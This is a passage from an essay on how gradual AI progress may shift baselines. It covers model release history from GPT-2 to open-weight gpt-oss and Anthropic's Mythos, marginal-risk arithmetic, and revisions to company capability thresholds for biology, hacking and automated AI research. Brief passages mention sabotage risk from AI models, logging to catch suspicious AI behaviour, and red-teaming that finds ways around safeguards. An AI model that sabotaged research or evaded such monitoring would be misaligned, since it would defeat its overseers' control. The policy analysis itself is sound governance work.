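These results weaken the doubters' claim that a gradual process gives people nothing to react to. Campaigners could replace a rising curve of AI test scores with a list showing, year by year, whether any AI system could do a particular job without human help. At some point the answer would change from no to yes, which would give people a date to argue about. AI companies could present the same history as a smooth curve. Both versions could be accurate, so the public's reaction may depend partly on whose version most people see.

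### Nobody to blame for a hot week

Making people notice a change does not give them anyone to condemn. Princeton's residents knew that they were skating less, but Liu told Grist that they "didn't necessarily connect this trend to climate change". Even those who did could not have named a culprit for a particular mild January, because billions of people have contributed to warming over generations and some unusual weather would happen without warming. Campaigners can try to stigmatize oil companies for their total emissions, but that depends on a long causal argument that people cannot infer from a hot week alone.

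Harm from AI is easier to attribute than unusual weather because a named company trains each leading model, chooses when to release it and profits from it. If an AI system causes serious harm, people can find out who built it without forty years of records. The weather studies may therefore understate how readily accumulated discontent could become stigma once people connect it to AI.

On the other hand, AI progress may cause less discontent to begin with. Extreme heat is unpleasant however often it comes, which is why Moore and colleagues could find distress even after people had stopped talking about the weather. A more capable chatbot is often more useful to the person using it, who may have no grievance to suppress. The finding about heat therefore applies better to the effects of AI that people experience as a loss, such as a worse job or a child's dependence on a chatbot, than to growing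 capability itself. Someone who has lost work to AI may stop talking about it after a few years and still resent it.

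## How releasing powerful language models became routine

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a program that could write several paragraphs of believable English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. In August 2025 OpenAI released a far more capable model that anyone could download for free. The releases in between are useful evidence of how caution changes, because developers usually explained their decisions in writing.

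### GPT-2 and the staged release

The 2019 program, GPT-2, was a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. The company published a small version of the model and a technical paper. It called this an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

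At that point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the policy of "staged release" in May, when it published the second of four versions, according to MIT Technology Review.

| Date | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker version |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
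| August 2019 | 774 million | Little evidence of misuse, and benefits from the earlier versions |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

The reason OpenAI gave in November for releasing the full GPT-2 model is a clear case of judging a step by the one before. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase over the 774-million version made it more inclined to publish. That increase was 0.19 points, but the increase over the 355-million version, published in May, was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. OpenAI had itself changed the baseline by releasing the 774-million version three months earlier. However,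 the scores were levelling off, which was a legitimate reason to think that the full model added little danger.

In another Cornell study, 72 percent of one group found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. In the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

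*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, found minimal evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam, but the company saw no sign that anyone had done it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and nine months without a discovered abuse is only modest evidence of safety. Still, OpenAI became less cautious partly because the feared harm did not appear, which is a sensible reason.

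### A norm against holding back

Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to be so secretive in February. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, describes a largely negative reaction among academics, who said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that the company had shown the full model to journalists while refusing it to academics. EFF also said that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that it was endangering the field's norm of open publication.

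In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. He argued that society must restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. People learned to distrust photographs, and he expected them to learn to distrust text.

Howard could not decide whether the model should be withheld. He estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could recreate it, so withholding it would not stop a foreign government from using such a model for propaganda. But a delay would give everyone else at least a couple of months to prepare.

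The history of GPT-2 is therefore a poor example of people gradually wearing down a taboo. AI researchers already regarded publishing as normal, and OpenAI tried to introduce a new restraint. The attempt met disapproval within days, too soon for gradual normalization to be the cause.

### From paid access to agents

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The company kept the model's weights (the trained parameters) private and sold access over the internet. Customers could generate text on the scale that had worried OpenAI in 2019, but the company argued that it could screen them and cut off anyone who misused the model. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for access, citing better safeguards.

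A year later, ChatGPT made a descendant of GPT-3 free to anyone with a web browser. The fear in 2019 had been that the public would be able to produce convincing text at little cost. OpenAI had since trained its models to refuse many harmful requests, and it said it needed user feedback to find the remaining faults.

Other developers let people download their models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, to limit misuse, but someone leaked them about a week later, in March. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports an earlier leak, of the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 12 days after its developer first offered access through a hosted service. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 openly for most commercial uses, arguing that outside scrutiny would make such models safer.

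In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. OpenAI had kept o1's weights private and hidden its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1's weights and let users see its full reasoning, saying it wanted to support research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

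OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The larger has about 75 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model the company once held back. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sam Altman wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concedes that attackers could retrain the models for harmful purposes and that the company could not then revoke access. To assess this risk, OpenAI staff acted as attackers and trained the larger model further in biology and hacking. The retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. The staff also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version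 without any such training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, grudgingly approved of this rule: "If you must go down this road, this seems like the right rule".

The gpt-oss models can also search the web and run code. People who worried about AI before 2015 often assumed that developers would keep a powerful system off the internet. When OpenAI let a version of GPT-3 browse the web in 2021, its researchers judged the model too weak to do serious harm that way but warned that the risk would grow with capability. In January 2025 the company released Operator, an agent that performs tasks in its own web browser, with safeguards such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) mentions Operator when it warns that testing each model in isolation may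 understate the risk from models that act through other systems.

OpenAI defended GPT-3, ChatGPT and Operator mainly by describing its controls, and those arguments would have made sense without any earlier model. Precedent mattered more when a company published a model's weights, because it gave up most of its control and could no longer promise to stop misuse.

Publishing a model's weights is also the closest thing in this history to a clear line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one published with its data and code. A developer can move through these levels gradually, but publishing the weights is a visible step, and nobody can reverse it once people have downloaded them. Yet it carries little stigma. Many researchers admire companies that publish weights, because they can then study and adapt models they could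 never afford to train. Publishing weights is a recognizable act, so the lack of one can't explain why little stigma formed here.

### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for assessing it. An analyst first names a specific threat and describes how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of what an open model adds, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left steps incomplete.

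Open models do not always meet this standard. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that they added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused clear harm.

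The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that by January 2025 there was "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by this standard. The argument is that if criminals can download an equally capable model elsewhere, a company that withholds its own does nothing to hinder them and deprives honest researchers and small firms of a useful tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal when a model only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

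This argument is sound for a single release but can go wrong over a series. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes a model and then ten successors, and that each successor adds 2 percent to losses from fraud over the model before it. After ten successors the losses are

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

times what they were with the first model. The last model stands about 22 percent above the first, though none of the ten releases looked large. A reviewer who blocks only models that add more than 5 percent to their predecessor's harm would never object, and after 35 successors the losses would have doubled. A reviewer who allows at most 10 percent above the first model would approve four successors and block the fifth, which would bring the total to 10.4 percent.

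Real tests would make the problem worse, because if a test can't detect a change smaller than 5 percent, its users could honestly report no increase ten times in a row even if there was a small one each time. Competing companies can also take turns justifying a release by pointing to the other's last model, so that no company is held accountable for the total increase. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, the baseline never falls.

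The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding. Raman and colleagues say that comparing each open model with earlier open releases would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They recommend comparing people who have the model with people who have no AI help, typically volunteers attempting the same task with an ordinary internet search. This baseline could also change as search engines add AI answers, so testers would have to specify what the comparison group may use and keep it the same from year to year.

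Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparison with older technology such as web search, so the baseline in their procedure does not have to move. The compounding comes from choosing the latest model as the reference. They also say that their procedure can't settle release decisions alone, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes letting developers publish weights only to the extent that they have demonstrated safety, regardless of what others have done. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for preset triggers for new evaluations, because a comparison made on release day can't show how much harm will follow. But it reserves the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones. An open model that always stayed just behind the closed leaders could become very dangerous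 without ever receiving those checks.

A fixed reference also has a drawback. If a rival has already published an equivalent of the fifth successor, blocking that successor will not reduce fraud. A single company therefore has a good reason to judge each release by the risk it adds to what is already available, even though everyone may end up worse off when all companies do so. A fixed limit makes much more sense as a rule for every developer than as one company's private policy.

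### When people stop calling it AI

How people use the label "AI" can also shift the baseline. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people tend to drop the label once machines perform a task reliably. He cites a folk definition of AI as a computer doing what people used to think only humans could do, so each success removes a task from the category. Many people now treat speech recognition on a phone as an ordinary tool. They may dismiss an older system by saying "That's just..." and describing how it works.

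Hawley also quotes the novelist Douglas Adams's joke that people find anything that existed when they were born natural, and anything invented before they turn 35 exciting. Adams says later inventions seem like the end of civilization until they have been around for about ten years and turn out to be all right.

Hawley offers examples rather than a survey, and he notes that the category also expands when marketers relabel old statistical methods as AI. If familiar tools lose the label, "AI" keeps referring to whatever is new and strange, which might help campaigners who want people to fear the next system. But people who intend to object only to "real AI" may never do so, because each new system soon comes to seem like an ordinary tool. A rule that names particular tasks or abilities avoids this problem.

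People do distinguish between tasks. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a 2025 survey by the journal Nature of 3,785 PhD students in science and medicine across 107 countries. About 52 percent were comfortable using AI to summarize scientific literature, but only 31 percent were comfortable using it to write a research article, and half were uncomfortable with that. Angelini and Lyrvall used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four profiles:

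| Profile | Share | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | Fairly comfortable with AI for tracking and summarizing literature, much less so for writing, data analysis and designing experiments |
| Status quo | 34% | Uncomfortable with all five tasks |
| All-purpose | 16% | Comfortable with all five |
| Undecided | 7% | Mostly answered "don't know" |

More than half of the students used AI in their research daily or weekly, but this had not led to general acceptance. The study also found no evidence that students in the first two years of a PhD, who had had AI tools from the start, held different attitudes from the rest. This is weak evidence against the idea that each new cohort accepts what it finds, although the cohorts were only a few years apart.

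Frequent users were less likely to belong to the sceptical "status quo" group. Using AI may have made them comfortable with it, or they may have used it because they were already comfortable, and a single survey can't show which. The respondents were also volunteers, and some students may be uncomfortable with a tool because it makes mistakes rather than because they think using it is wrong. Angelini and Lyrvall think attitudes could still shift in either direction. For now, their results suggest that people can welcome AI in one part of their work while resisting it in another, and any stigma might likewise apply to some uses and not others. But the students answered questions about their own use of AI, not about whether companies should build stronger models.

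### Anthropic restricts its Mythos models

In 2026 a leading company again kept a model from the public. By February Anthropic had trained the first of a more powerful class of models called Mythos. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in October that the company had held this model back for about four months (*Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, 2026). Only a few partners could use it, to strengthen their defences against hacking, until Anthropic considered its safeguards ready in June. Amodei, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier, said the wait had given many companies time to prepare.

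The evidence of danger was better than in 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also explains that a temporary restriction can help because the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best systems before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Howard had made much the same argument about GPT-2. It rebuts part of the marginal-risk argument, because withholding a capability can be worthwhile even if it will soon be available elsewhere.

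Mythos is a counterexample to the claim that companies only become less cautious over time. After years in which companies had released ever stronger models, Anthropic held back a model it could have sold because of a sudden jump in one dangerous ability. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic later withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, in June 2026, after a US export control order. Anthropic could reverse the release because the weights were closed, which nobody could do with gpt-oss because its weights are public.

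It is more doubtful that withholding has returned as a norm. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This looks like a product tier, though a tier can still serve a safety purpose, much as a pharmacy sells some drugs only on prescription. But prescription rules are backed by law and by social disapproval of those who break them. There is little sign that an AI company loses standing by releasing what Anthropic would restrict, and some companies' written policies let them relax safeguards if a rival does.

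Restricted access can also keep out people who might find problems. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI did not get to test the model before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. If withholding were an established safety norm, official testers would probably be among the first to receive a model.

The criticism of Anthropic suggests that some expectations have changed. In 2019 OpenAI's critics accused it of holding back too much. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, citing its huge purchases of computing power and its use of Claude for part of its own research. According to 凤凰网, he also said that Anthropic's employees would have condemned OpenAI for the same conduct. Calvin speaks for a different community from the academics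 who wanted GPT-2 published, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind. But people who object to Anthropic's speed now have enough influence that its chief executive answers them in public by listing the sales he gave up.

Amodei's defence was about what Anthropic did with a model after training it. OpenAI had likewise finished GPT-2 before deciding who could have it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that even when Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, the models it already offered stayed available. The whole industry could adopt the custom of giving defenders early access without anyone coming to think that building a more powerful model was wrong.

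## Whether AI companies' written capability limits hold or move

A company that compares each AI model only with the last one can approve every release without noticing how much its models' abilities have grown overall. Companies write capability thresholds to prevent this. They describe in advance a level of ability they would consider dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and state what they will do when a model reaches it. This keeps the baseline in the earlier arithmetic model fixed, however many AI models the company releases.

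Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI's models were then well short of the abilities listed in the framework, and OpenAI later said it wanted to plan its response before those abilities arrived. Both documents are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. By contrast, changing a limit fixed in law, such as the 14-day rule for embryo research, requires persuading a legislature.

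### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's framework covers three main kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and, for more dangerous models, a Critical one. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI promised not to deploy models that could pose severe risks until it had built safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" those risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, a model that reaches High in biology needs security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical models would need. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

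Anthropic originally organized its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Both companies test their models to see whether they have reached a threshold. At first, poor scores were enough to show that they had not, since a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how this argument weakened. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology, in July 2024. By September an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent that human experts scored. When a model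 scores this high, the company can no longer use the test to show that it is safe, though the score does not prove that it is dangerous.

Both companies have treated such doubt as a reason for caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic did this because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biology threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. In 2026 OpenAI likewise announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, whereas its earlier models had reached only High.

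The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that it was unsafe. In these two cases, by contrast, uncertainty counted against the company's own product, which is good evidence that a written threshold can hold. But the safeguards behind a threshold can still fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

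### How the companies changed their policies

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

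This is the marginal-risk argument written as a company rule. The conditions make the rule harder to abuse, and outsiders would know about any adjustment because OpenAI has to announce it. But OpenAI's limit still depends partly on its least careful competitor, because staying more protective than a rival takes very little if that rival has almost no safeguards.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists changes since the first version. In October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold. It also stopped automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for them.

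The same revision doubled the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026), in its record of the policy's history, admits that its latest round at the time had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company explained that the short interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. That reason is sensible, but a company that was gradually loosening its limits would probably give the same one.

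In March 2025 Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the biological risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. The argument is plausible, but the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard because it would soon have to meet it.

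The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

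Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a model that capable can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for the case that worries it, where a careless competitor could soon match its model, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

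Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments. But people had understood it as a promise, so they were condemning a specific broken commitment, which is different from condemning the attempt to build stronger AI.

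Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, set itself public safety goals, and obtain an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request further reviews. In July it loosened a requirement to show fully unredacted reports to all regular staff, so that it now has to show them to at least 200 employees.

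### A line through automated research

The threshold for automated AI research is hard to define because, as MIRI argued in the debate over sabotage, AI takes over the work gradually. Anthropic has written at least five versions of the threshold since October 2024. The first covered AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split it in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically.

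On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published the report on the model's sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold. Anthropic kept the safeguard by analysing sabotage in its regular Risk Reports. But it removed a marker of progress towards automated research just as its models were approaching that threshold, and the current policy says only that adding earlier thresholds "may be sensible".

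Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might double in speed, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double speed it would grow by

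9 × 9 = 81

times in one year.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his estimate. Even if he is right, Anthropic could be below its threshold. Doubling the speed of progress takes more than doubling what researchers produce, because further discoveries may become harder to make.

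The July revision also settled how to treat AI's contribution when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, however much the tools contributed, because the trend might continue without speeding up. That fits the aim of detecting a runaway process, but it means AI could account for half the pace of progress without meeting the threshold.

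The baseline can also move. Anthropic's threshold is double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If that pace is 1, the threshold is 2. If people then raise the pace to 1.4 by their own efforts and keep it there for three generations of models, the threshold rises to 2.8. A later pace of 2.4 would meet the threshold only if Anthropic attributed much of the earlier gain to AI. Its staff therefore have to decide how much of a speed-up came from AI before they can say how close they are to the threshold.

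### How Anthropic decided in 2026

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

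Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again rates the risk as low, for two reasons. The model was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and its ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". The first reason compares the model with people, who are a fairly stable reference point. The second compares it with recent models, which is the habit that thresholds are supposed to break, since a model can be in line with current trends even when those trends are quickly approaching the threshold.

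By then the company's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The public statement was true, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

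METR then assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it.

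Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. The version of 26 October stated that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. An amended version filed on 10 November, which Zinner quotes, stated that "we have met this threshold" because of the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

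The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction. Anthropic deserves some credit for the second statement, because it could have pointed to the system card and waited, and nobody outside had enough evidence to contradict it. But a written limit gives people a definite event to react to only if they hear about it, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic had declared that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, and the public could learn this by comparing drafts of a prospectus.

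Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, including by AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and deeper checks on its models' behaviour. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has already met one related goal by building an automated system that finds ways around its biology safeguards.

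None of these plans requires a halt. But on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait two weeks before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI. The company went beyond its written plan, since the policy lists neither step for this threshold.

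### Gradual progress with sudden effects

Anthropic counts acceleration that it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. This matters because steady improvement can have abrupt effects, as with the imagined system that gained an IQ point a day. Chess puts numbers on the idea. On the Elo rating scale, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent can expect to score, counting a draw as half a win,

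1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game. Suppose that a program starts 1,000 points behind a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year, about the rate at which real programs improved. In the first ten years, the grandmaster's expected score falls only from 99.7 to 94.7 percent. Between the fifteenth and twenty-fifth years, it falls from 81 to 19 percent.

Automated research could have a sharper effect, because any work that still needs people slows the whole process down. If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 percent makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. The step from 90 to 99 percent might look like a routine improvement on a test. Real gains would be smaller, since experiments also need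 computing time, but automating the last few human tasks would still speed up research far more than automating the first few.

A threshold that depends on observed results can therefore be reached too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes progress at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first, since seven months at that pace would bring 35 months' worth. The post also criticizes OpenAI for certifying the result itself and for not defining "several months". It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that AI can complete tasks that would take a person two months, with a 50% success rate.

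A numerical threshold would be clearer, but it is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. METR's staff have warned that its measurements, the best known of this kind, are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Companies may have to choose between a precise threshold that they can't measure reliably and a vague one that leaves the decision to their judgment.

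### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company is probably learning if its revisions follow new safety information, and probably drifting if they follow competitive events. They also expect a drifting company's language to become more permissive and its provisions for adjusting to rivals to become entrenched.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | What the test suggests |
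|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic removes the trigger for self-copying models and tests less often | The trigger was set too low, and rushed tests were poor | Mostly learning, though a missed deadline came first |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | A rival could change the overall danger | Drift, with conditions |
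| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | They add little to the biology risk | Unclear, because the standard took effect eight days later |
| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 | It could not rule out the biology threshold | Learning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to meet the strictest standards alone | A careful company that paused could fall behind careless ones | Drift, though it added reports and outside review |
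| July 2026 | Anthropic requires overall AI progress to speed up | The threshold was hard to define | Unclear |

The two entries marked as drift are the most important changes in the table, and both companies' policies now include provisions about rivals, as Barkett and colleagues would predict. But neither company said that a particular release had forced the change. Both were preparing for something a competitor might do. The February 2026 rewrite also came two weeks after Anthropic admitted it was struggling to rule out a threshold, so new safety information and competition could both have contributed. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own explanations, and a company that weakens a commitment has an obvious interest in attributing the change to something it learned.

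The test also doesn't separate why a policy changed from whether it became stricter or looser. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that finds a much better safeguard at similar cost, which would make its policy stricter in response to a competitor. Removing the trigger for self-copying models loosened the policy, but may still have been correct.

A more serious problem is that much of the drift at NASA, the case on which Barkett and colleagues base their argument, would have looked like learning by this standard. NASA's staff accepted more O-ring damage after laboratory tests, calculations and inspections. Someone checking an AI company's revisions therefore has to judge whether the new evidence justified the looser rule, which is difficult when the company has removed the best evidence from the public version.

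Anthropic's next revision should be more revealing than the earlier ones, because the company now says it has met the research threshold. If it raises the threshold again or weakens the plans attached to it while its rivals press ahead, drift will be a much better explanation for the revisions. If it carries out those plans and publishes enough for outsiders to check them, the revisions will look more like an honest attempt to define something nobody had measured before.

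## Human embryo research and the first gene-edited babies

Anthropic can rewrite its own capability thresholds, but British scientists who study human embryos must work within limits set by Parliament. Those limits go back to a sudden event, the birth of Louise Brown in Oldham, England, in July 1978. She was the first person born after in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine an egg and sperm in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb.

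### How IVF became ordinary

Newspapers around the world celebrated the birth, but many people were suspicious of "test-tube babies". *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) recounts that the British public worried about scientists secretly manipulating embryos, and that a growing anti-abortion movement considered IVF inherently immoral. Critics in Parliament warned that it could "destroy the sanctity of family life".

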